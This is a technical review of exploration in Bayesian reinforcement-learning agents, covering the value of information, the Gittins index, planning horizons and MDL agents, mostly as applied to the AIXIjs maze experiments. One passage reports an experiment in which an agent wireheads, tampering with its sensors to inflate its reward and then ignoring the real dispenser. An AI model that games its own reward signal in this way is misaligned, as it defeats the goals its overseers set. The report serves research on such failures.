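Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information, unlike most goods, does not always become less valuable per unit as a buyer gets more of it. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the later debate to their observation and shows that whether the value per unit falls depends on how one measures the amount of information.

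The same thing happens if the agent gets a single signal of varying quality. Suppose the signal is right with probability x, where x is at least 0.5. If x is below 0.7, the agent ignores the signal and wins 70% of the time. If x is above 0.7, the agent follows it and wins with probability x. The signal is therefore worth nothing up to x = 0.7, and x − 0.7 above that. If the agent starts out undecided between the doors, any signal better than chance will determine its choice and improve its odds. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* notes that the original result assumes finitely many states and signals, and gives conditions under which it holds more generally.

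Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find the same pattern when a researcher must choose the best of several options using a limited number of measurements. If there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure each one a little. With the doors, for example, three signals about one pair are worth 0.02, but one signal about each of three such pairs is worth nothing. Frazier and Powell also show that the value of information rises more slowly once the researcher has measured each option often enough.

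A one-step planner values a signal as if the agent had to choose a door immediately afterwards. It values the first signal at zero and declines it if it costs anything. The agent's belief then stays at 0.7, so the next calculation gives the same answer and the agent never looks. A planner that considers three signals in advance takes into account that they might change the choice. It can also plan to stop as soon as one signal supports the first door, which reduces the average number of signals it buys to 1.68. Starting is then worthwhile if each signal costs less than about 1.2% of the prize.

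The value of a weak signal also depends on what else the agent will learn. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that a small amount of information can become valuable when the agent knows that more is coming. If the agent at the doors will receive two free signals, a third is worth 0.02, although one signal on its own was worthless.

Weak evidence is still useful for some goals. If the agent must state a probability and is penalized by the square of its error, it can adjust its estimate a little after each signal, and the first signal lowers its expected loss from 0.210 to 0.203. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) uses a quadratic loss of this kind. A knowledge-seeking agent would also want the first signal, since it expects to gain 0.024 bits from it. This is a practical argument for an information bonus, which can get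 a short-sighted planner to start collecting evidence that is useful only in quantity.

This problem does not appear in the standard maze, because one payout identifies the dispenser, so a single visit can always change what the agent does next. A maze with a signpost that points the right way only 60% of the time would be a better test.

### Acting on the simplest hypothesis

Noise causes the most trouble for an agent that waits for certainty before abandoning a hypothesis. The minimum description length (MDL) agent, which Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2011, works this way. It follows the best policy for the simplest hypothesis that the evidence has not falsified, and moves to the next simplest only when an observation proves the current one impossible.

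The maze hypotheses differ only in the dispenser's location, so they are about equally complex. Aslanides instead ranked them by their place in the program's list, which goes through the grid row by row from the top left. The first hypothesis puts the dispenser on the agent's starting tile, so the best policy under it is to stay there.

At θ = 0.75, the agent waited on that tile for the whole simulation. Each empty step made the hypothesis less likely but not impossible. By step 200, its probability in a 50-tile maze would be about 10^(−122). Aslanides notes that the agent would leave the tile in a long enough run, because the computer would round the probability down to zero. With standard JavaScript numbers, that would take about 535 empty steps.

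This is a fault in the stopping rule more than in the preference for simplicity. Aslanides and colleagues give a more general version of the agent, which picks the hypothesis with the lowest value of

K(ν) − λ Σ log₂ ν(e),

where the sum runs over all the percepts so far. K(ν) is the complexity of the hypothesis in bits, and λ sets how much the evidence counts. At λ = 1, an empty visit adds 2 bits to a tile's score if θ = 0.75, and 0.15 bits if θ = 0.1. If the next hypothesis is one bit more complex, the agent moves on after one empty visit in the first case and after seven in the second. Neither the thesis nor the paper tests this version in the noisy maze.

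When Aslanides set θ to 1, a single empty visit falsified a hypothesis. The MDL agent then went through the tiles in order and earned considerably more than the Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior. He explains that the Bayes-optimal agent gave substantial probability to distant parts of the maze and went to search them before finishing the tiles near the start.

The test favoured the MDL agent, though. Aslanides describes the true location as one of the simplest in the list, so an agent working through the list in order was bound to reach it early. If the dispenser had been in the bottom row, it would have looked there last. The Bayes-optimal agent also did worse at θ = 1 than at θ = 0.75, which has to do with its short planning horizon. The result therefore shows the benefit of a prior that happens to fit the maze. A Bayes-optimal agent could get the same benefit from a prior that put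 more weight on nearby tiles, without getting stuck when the dispenser was unreliable.

### Why the results vary so much between runs

The Bayes-optimal agent's average reward in the standard maze varied widely across Aslanides's 50 runs. He attributes this to the dispenser's position in a corner, the many passages where the agent can lose time, and noise, since the agent can step on the right tile and get no reward.

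Box search gives an idea of how much noise alone contributes. If L tiles are equally likely and the agent can move freely between them, it searches all of them in rounds. Lidbetter shows that it needs L/θ − (L−1)/2 looks on average. The table gives this average for 50 tiles, along with the standard deviation, which follows from the same reasoning.

| Payout probability θ | Average number of looks | Standard deviation | Chance of finding nothing in 200 looks |
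|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 36 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 476 | 475 | 66% |

Lowering θ from 1 to 0.75 makes the search about two-thirds longer on average and its length two and a half times as variable. Three times out of four, the agent finds the dispenser in the first round, as it would without noise. Otherwise it has to try up to 49 other tiles before it gets back to the right one. In a real maze it also has to walk there, and its planner may not take it back within 200 steps.

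These delays have a large effect on reward. Over a run of 200 steps, an agent that reaches the dispenser at step 20 and stays there averages about 67 per step. One that settles there only at step 150 averages about 18, and one that never finds it averages −1. The randomness of the payouts after discovery matters little by comparison, since the average reward of the agent that arrives at step 20 has a standard deviation of only about 3.

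This is consistent with Aslanides's results for an agent that knew the dispenser's location from the start. That agent's rewards varied far less between runs, and he attributes most of the remaining variation to the dispenser. It still earned less than the best possible policy, because the planner wasted simulations on plans such as going left, right and left again. Thompson sampling was more consistently slow, as none of its 50 runs found the dispenser before step 50.

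The shaded bands in both works' graphs show one standard deviation between runs. The standard error of the average over 50 runs is about a seventh as large, so two agents can differ reliably even where their bands overlap. For example, the KL agent's 11-point lead over the Square agent in exploring the one-dispenser maze is about 2.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

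## How the planning horizon changes exploration

Noisy evidence makes a search take longer, and a longer search is worthwhile only if the agent has enough time left to use what it finds. The time left matters most when the agent already has a reward and must leave it to look for a better one.

### How likely the better tile has to be

Suppose the agent has H steps left and stands on a safe tile that gives a reward of s per step. An untried tile d steps away gives 100 per step with probability w and otherwise gives nothing. The agent gets no reward while walking, and it sees which kind of tile it has reached when it arrives.

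- Staying earns sH.
- Going earns 100(H−d) if the tile pays.
- Going earns s(H−2d) if the tile is empty, because the agent walks back.

Going is better on average when 100w(H−d) + (1−w)s(H−2d) > sH. Solving for w gives

w > 2ds / [100(H−d) − s(H−2d)].

The top of the fraction is the reward that a wasted round trip costs. The bottom is the difference between a successful trip and a wasted one, and it grows with H. With d = 5, the agent needs these probabilities:

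| Safe reward per step | 20 steps left | 100 steps left | 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 90 | never worthwhile | 64% | 9% |

At s = 50 the formula reduces to 2d/H, so doubling the time left has the same effect as halving the distance. With ten steps or fewer left, the agent gains nothing by walking to a tile five steps away, even if the tile is certain to give 100. If the better tile gives a reward only some of the time, the agent may have to wait there for several steps before giving up. A wasted trip then takes longer, which raises the threshold.

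Traps change the result because they reduce reward on every later step, whereas a wasted round trip reduces it by 2ds only once. As the horizon grows, the loss from the round trip becomes negligible, but the highest acceptable ratio of trap probability to prize probability stays the same. A longer horizon therefore makes an agent more willing to risk mistakes it can undo, but not traps.

### Discounting as a horizon

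An agent that discounts geometrically has no last step, but the same comparison works. The threshold becomes

w > s(1 − γ^(2d)) / (100γ^d − sγ^(2d)).

The table gives it for s = 50 and d = 5, next to two measures of how far ahead the discounted weight extends.

| Discount factor γ | Steps that carry 95% of the weight | Share in the first 6 steps | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 47% | 78% |
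| 0.95 | 59 | 26% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 299 | 6% | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The thresholds for discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same as those for 100 and 1,000 remaining steps, because the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999.

By this calculation, the standard AIXIjs agent, with γ = 0.99, should give up a reward of 50 for a 10% chance of 100 five steps away. But its planner simulates only six steps, and over six steps no probability of finding the 100 is high enough to justify giving up the 50. A discount factor of about 0.61 would put 95% of the weight within those six steps, so the short planning horizon makes the agent act as if its discount factor were far lower than 0.99.

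### The Gittins index

The statistician John Gittins developed a general way to price untried options in the 1970s. Each option gets a number, its index. This is the fixed reward per step that would leave an agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the option first, with the right to switch to the fixed reward at any time. In symbols it is the highest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

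E[Σ γ^t r_t] / E[Σ γ^t],

where both sums run until the agent stops. Choosing the option with the highest index at every step maximises expected discounted reward under these conditions:

- The options are independent.
- Only the chosen option changes.
- Switching costs nothing.
- Discounting is geometric and the future has no end.

Suppose an option either pays 100 on every step, with probability w, or never pays, and the first try reveals which. Its Gittins index is 100w/(1−γ(1−w)), where γ is the discount factor. With w = 10%, the first try pays 10 on average, but the index is 53 at γ = 0.9 and 92 at γ = 0.99. The index is higher than 10 because the agent can keep the option if it pays and drop it if it doesn't.

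The best-known tables cover a lever that pays 1 with an unknown probability, when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, so its expected payout is 0.5. The published index is 0.703 at γ = 0.9 and 0.870 at γ = 0.99. The more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, should therefore give up a guaranteed 0.86 per step to try a lever that it expects to pay 0.5.

An untried tile in the independent-tile version of AIXIjs is such a lever, since the agent starts with one imaginary payout and one imaginary empty visit. With the maze's rewards of 100 and −1, the tile's index value is about 70 at γ = 0.9 and about 87 at γ = 0.99. The standard dispenser is worth about 75 per step, so an agent that planned perfectly would stay there at γ = 0.9 but leave to try an adjacent untried tile at γ = 0.99. An agent that plans exactly six steps ahead would also stay, because the break-even reward over six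 steps is about 65.

This may help explain why the agent with independent tiles stopped exploring at around step 150 in the standard maze. Its beliefs and discount factor would have justified trying any untried neighbour, so the planner is a more likely cause than the prior. This can't be proved from the index, because the remaining untried tiles may have been several steps away, and walking to them breaks the condition that switching takes no time. The one-dispenser maze also breaks the first condition, because its tiles are not independent.

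### When a growing horizon is enough

With a fixed discount factor, a hypothesis is not worth testing if its probability is low enough. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) showed that a growing horizon can remove this limit.

In his first theorem, rewards are bounded and undiscounted, and the agent knows that it will live for m steps. The hypothesis class is finite or countable and contains the true environment, and every hypothesis in it has a positive prior weight. Suppose we can choose a policy for each m so that, in every environment in the class, the average reward approaches the best possible as m grows. Then choosing the Bayes-optimal policy for each m also achieves this.

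The proof compares weighted losses, where a policy's loss in an environment is how much less it earns than the best policy there:

1. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the prior. Its average loss, weighted by the prior, is therefore no larger than any other policy's. Call the other policy's average loss Δ.
2. No loss is negative, so the true environment's share of the Bayes-optimal policy's average, w_μ times its loss there, is at most Δ.
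3. Its loss in the true environment is therefore at most Δ/w_μ.

Suppose the dispenser is equally likely to be in any of 50 locations, and a simple sweep of the maze never loses more than 5,000 compared with an agent that knows the location. The Bayes-optimal agent then loses at most 50 × 5,000 = 250,000, wherever the dispenser is. Over a million steps, that is at most 0.25 per step, and this per-step bound shrinks as the agent's lifetime grows.

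This theorem is about a series of agents, each with a longer life than the last. A second theorem covers a single agent that discounts future rewards. It applies if, for every step k, some policy could take over at that step, and the values of these policies approach the best possible value as k grows, with probability 1, in every environment in the class. The Bayes-optimal agent's value then also approaches the best possible value. The replacement policies must meet this condition starting from the history that the Bayes-optimal agent produced, however little it explored.

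Hutter shows that such policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent observes the current state and some policy visits every state infinitely often. The replacement policy acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. Without discounting, the random phase can take m^(2/3) of the agent's m steps. If m is a million, that is 10,000 steps, or 1%.

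With discounting, the random phase's share of the remaining weight has to approach zero. If γ_k is the weight on the reward at step k, the exact conditions are that the weights have a finite sum and that γ_(k+1)/γ_k approaches 1. Geometric discounting fails the second condition because the ratio is always γ. Weights of 1/k² meet both conditions and make the agent look further ahead as time passes. The table shows how this affects the share of the remaining weight taken up by 100 random steps, and the probability needed to justify leaving a reward of 50 for a possible 100 five steps away.

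| Step | Weight in the next 100 steps, γ = 0.99 | Weight in the next 100 steps, 1/k² | Probability needed, 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |

With the 1/k² weights, any positive probability eventually exceeds the threshold. So in environments of this kind, an agent that gives every hypothesis some probability will return to a promising option. The agent that abandoned the better of two levers, while still giving it a 1.2% chance of being the better one, would go back to it.

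Orseau's negative theorem still holds because his barren corridor lengthens to match the agent's horizon, so entering is worthwhile only if the probability that the corridor is rich is at least about one half. The condition of Hutter's theorem also fails here. An agent that has always stayed on its tile has learned nothing about the corridor, so no policy that took over from it could be nearly optimal whether or not the corridor is rich. The condition also fails when there are traps, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

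Inq becomes optimal in every computable environment, while the Bayes-optimal agent does not. This is consistent with the theorem because Inq does not meet the theorem's condition. Inq relies on evidence from its own expeditions, and it would have none of that evidence if it took over at step 10,000 from an agent that had never entered the corridor.

A designer can't get the same benefit just by moving the planner's cut-off further away as the agent ages. Hutter warns that an agent that plans up to step k² when it is at step k can perform very badly. Suppose an agent can claim a reward once, at any step j, and then receives 1 on each of the next j steps. At step 10 it plans up to step 100, so the best plan is to claim at step 50. At step 11 it plans up to step 121 and prefers step 60. It keeps postponing and never receives anything. The 1/k² weights avoid this because the weight on a given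 step stays the same as the agent ages, and under them it is best to claim at once.

### Rewards beyond the planner's reach

Discounting reduces the value of a distant reward gradually, but a planner gives no value at all to a reward beyond its horizon.

Aslanides tested this with a chain of states and an agent that already knew exactly how the chain worked, so any mistake was a mistake in planning. One action gives a reward of 4 immediately and sends the agent back to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. The agent found the better policy only with a planning horizon of six or more. Over five steps, repeating the first action earns 20 and repeating the second earns 0. Changing the discount factor doesn't help a five-step planner, because the 1,000 is beyond its horizon. Over six steps, the second action is better even at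 γ = 0.5, where repeating it is worth about 31, compared with about 8 for the first.

In another of his mazes, one tile lets the agent tamper with its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10^16. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until it came within six steps of the tile, then went straight there and ignored the dispenser from then on. An agent that planned far enough ahead would have headed for the tile from the start, because the reward is so large even after discounting. This agent's goal never changed, and it had kept searching for the dispenser only because its planning horizon was too short to reach the tile.

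A short planning horizon often does less harm in the standard maze. Aslanides reports that a horizon of two was often enough for an agent with a uniform prior, because it could "follow its nose" from tile to tile. A more promising untried tile is usually next door, so looking two steps ahead keeps the agent moving. He adds that this works only if the maze doesn't have too many dead ends, but he gives no figures.

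### Longer plans need more simulations

The obvious remedy is a longer planning horizon, but Aslanides found that the agent's performance was not very sensitive to it. He kept the number of simulations at 600, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, the figures are:

| Planning horizon | Possible action sequences | Simulations per sequence | Share of discounted weight at γ = 0.99 |
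|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 2% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1 for every 26 | 6% |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1 for every 16,000 | 10% |

If the planner chose actions at random, it would follow a particular six-step route in only about one decision out of 26. Tree search does much better when the first part of a route looks promising, but in a corridor of empty tiles, no early step does. The planner can therefore miss a reward that lies within its planning horizon. This is less of a problem in the chain, where two actions over six steps give only 64 sequences.

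More simulations did help in tests with the informed agent, which had been told where the dispenser was. With very few, the agent never found it. About 400 seemed a realistic minimum, and performance approached the best possible as the number rose. Aslanides treats 400 as a lower limit for an agent that has to search, because each of its simulations also depends on which hypothesis the planner draws.

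The program keeps the useful part of its search tree after an action only if that action did not change the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, it starts a new tree. An agent that is exploring successfully therefore discards its earlier planning most often, so the tests on the informed agent probably understate how many simulations exploration needs.

Exploration also depends on the planner's bonus for rarely tried actions, whose size depends on a constant C. The agent did best on the chain with C between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.01, the planner settled on the quick reward before it had found the distant one. At 1 and above, it found the distant reward, but not reliably, because it spread its simulations over too many plans. Both the value used in the other planning tests (1) and the usual setting given by Aslanides and colleagues (√2) fall in this unreliable range, though the best value in the maze may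 well differ.

These problems limit the other agents as well. With a longer horizon, Thompson sampling also commits to wrong locations for longer, and a one-step planner skips weak signals that would be useful in combination.

### Why a reliable dispenser made the agent do worse

Aslanides and colleagues found that the Bayes-optimal agent collected less reward when the dispenser always gave reward than when it did so three-quarters of the time. This is surprising because a reliable dispenser gives more reward and takes fewer visits to find. With perfect planning, and averaged over all the dispenser's possible locations, the agent could not do worse with the reliable dispenser, because it could act as though a quarter of the rewards had not appeared and still collect them. The cause must therefore be the planner or the particular maze.

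They blame the short planning horizon. Hard falsification soon leaves the agent with only a few possible locations, and if none is within six steps, every plan looks equally bad.

A small example shows how an agent gets into this position. Suppose a dead end of three untried tiles lies to its left and a corridor of 20 untried tiles lies to its right. If it explores the dead end first, it reaches each of the 20 corridor tiles six steps later, a total delay of 120 steps. If it explores the corridor first, it reaches each of the three dead-end tiles 40 steps later, which is also a total of 120. Both orders are equally good on average, so an agent that goes right has not yet made a mistake.

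When the agent reaches the far end of the corridor, it knows the dispenser must be in the dead end, but the nearest of those tiles is 21 steps away. Every tile within its planner's range has zero probability of containing the dispenser. If the agent picks at random between going left, going right and standing still, it needs about 350 steps on average to get back within six steps of the dead end, and a standard run lasts only 200 steps.

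This fits the agent's tendency to go deeper into the maze before finishing exploring the tiles near the start, which Aslanides attributes partly to its limited foresight.

An unreliable dispenser seems to help because one empty visit doesn't rule out a tile. At θ = 0.75, each of the 20 corridor tiles still has a probability of 3.1% after one empty visit, and each tile in the dead end has 12.5%. A second visit to a corridor tile is worth about 1.4, while a third is worth about −0.4. The agent therefore does better to revisit tiles it has tried once than to stay where it is, and that route leads to the dead end. This soft falsification leaves some probability near the agent, which can lead it to the destination even though the destination is beyond its planning horizon.

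The effect may be too weak to explain the whole result. When the agent has tried 20 of a maze's 50 possible locations once each, a second visit is worth only about 0.4 more than a third visit. A planner with 600 noisy simulations could easily miss that difference. Aslanides and his co-authors also did not repeat the reliable-dispenser experiment with a longer horizon, which would have tested their explanation directly.

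The agent has a map, so it doesn't need to simulate single steps to find the way back. The score from search theory, chance of success per unit of time, falls with distance but doesn't drop to zero at the seventh step. A program could use this score for tiles outside the planner's reach, and the agent would then go straight back to the dead end when it reached the end of the corridor.
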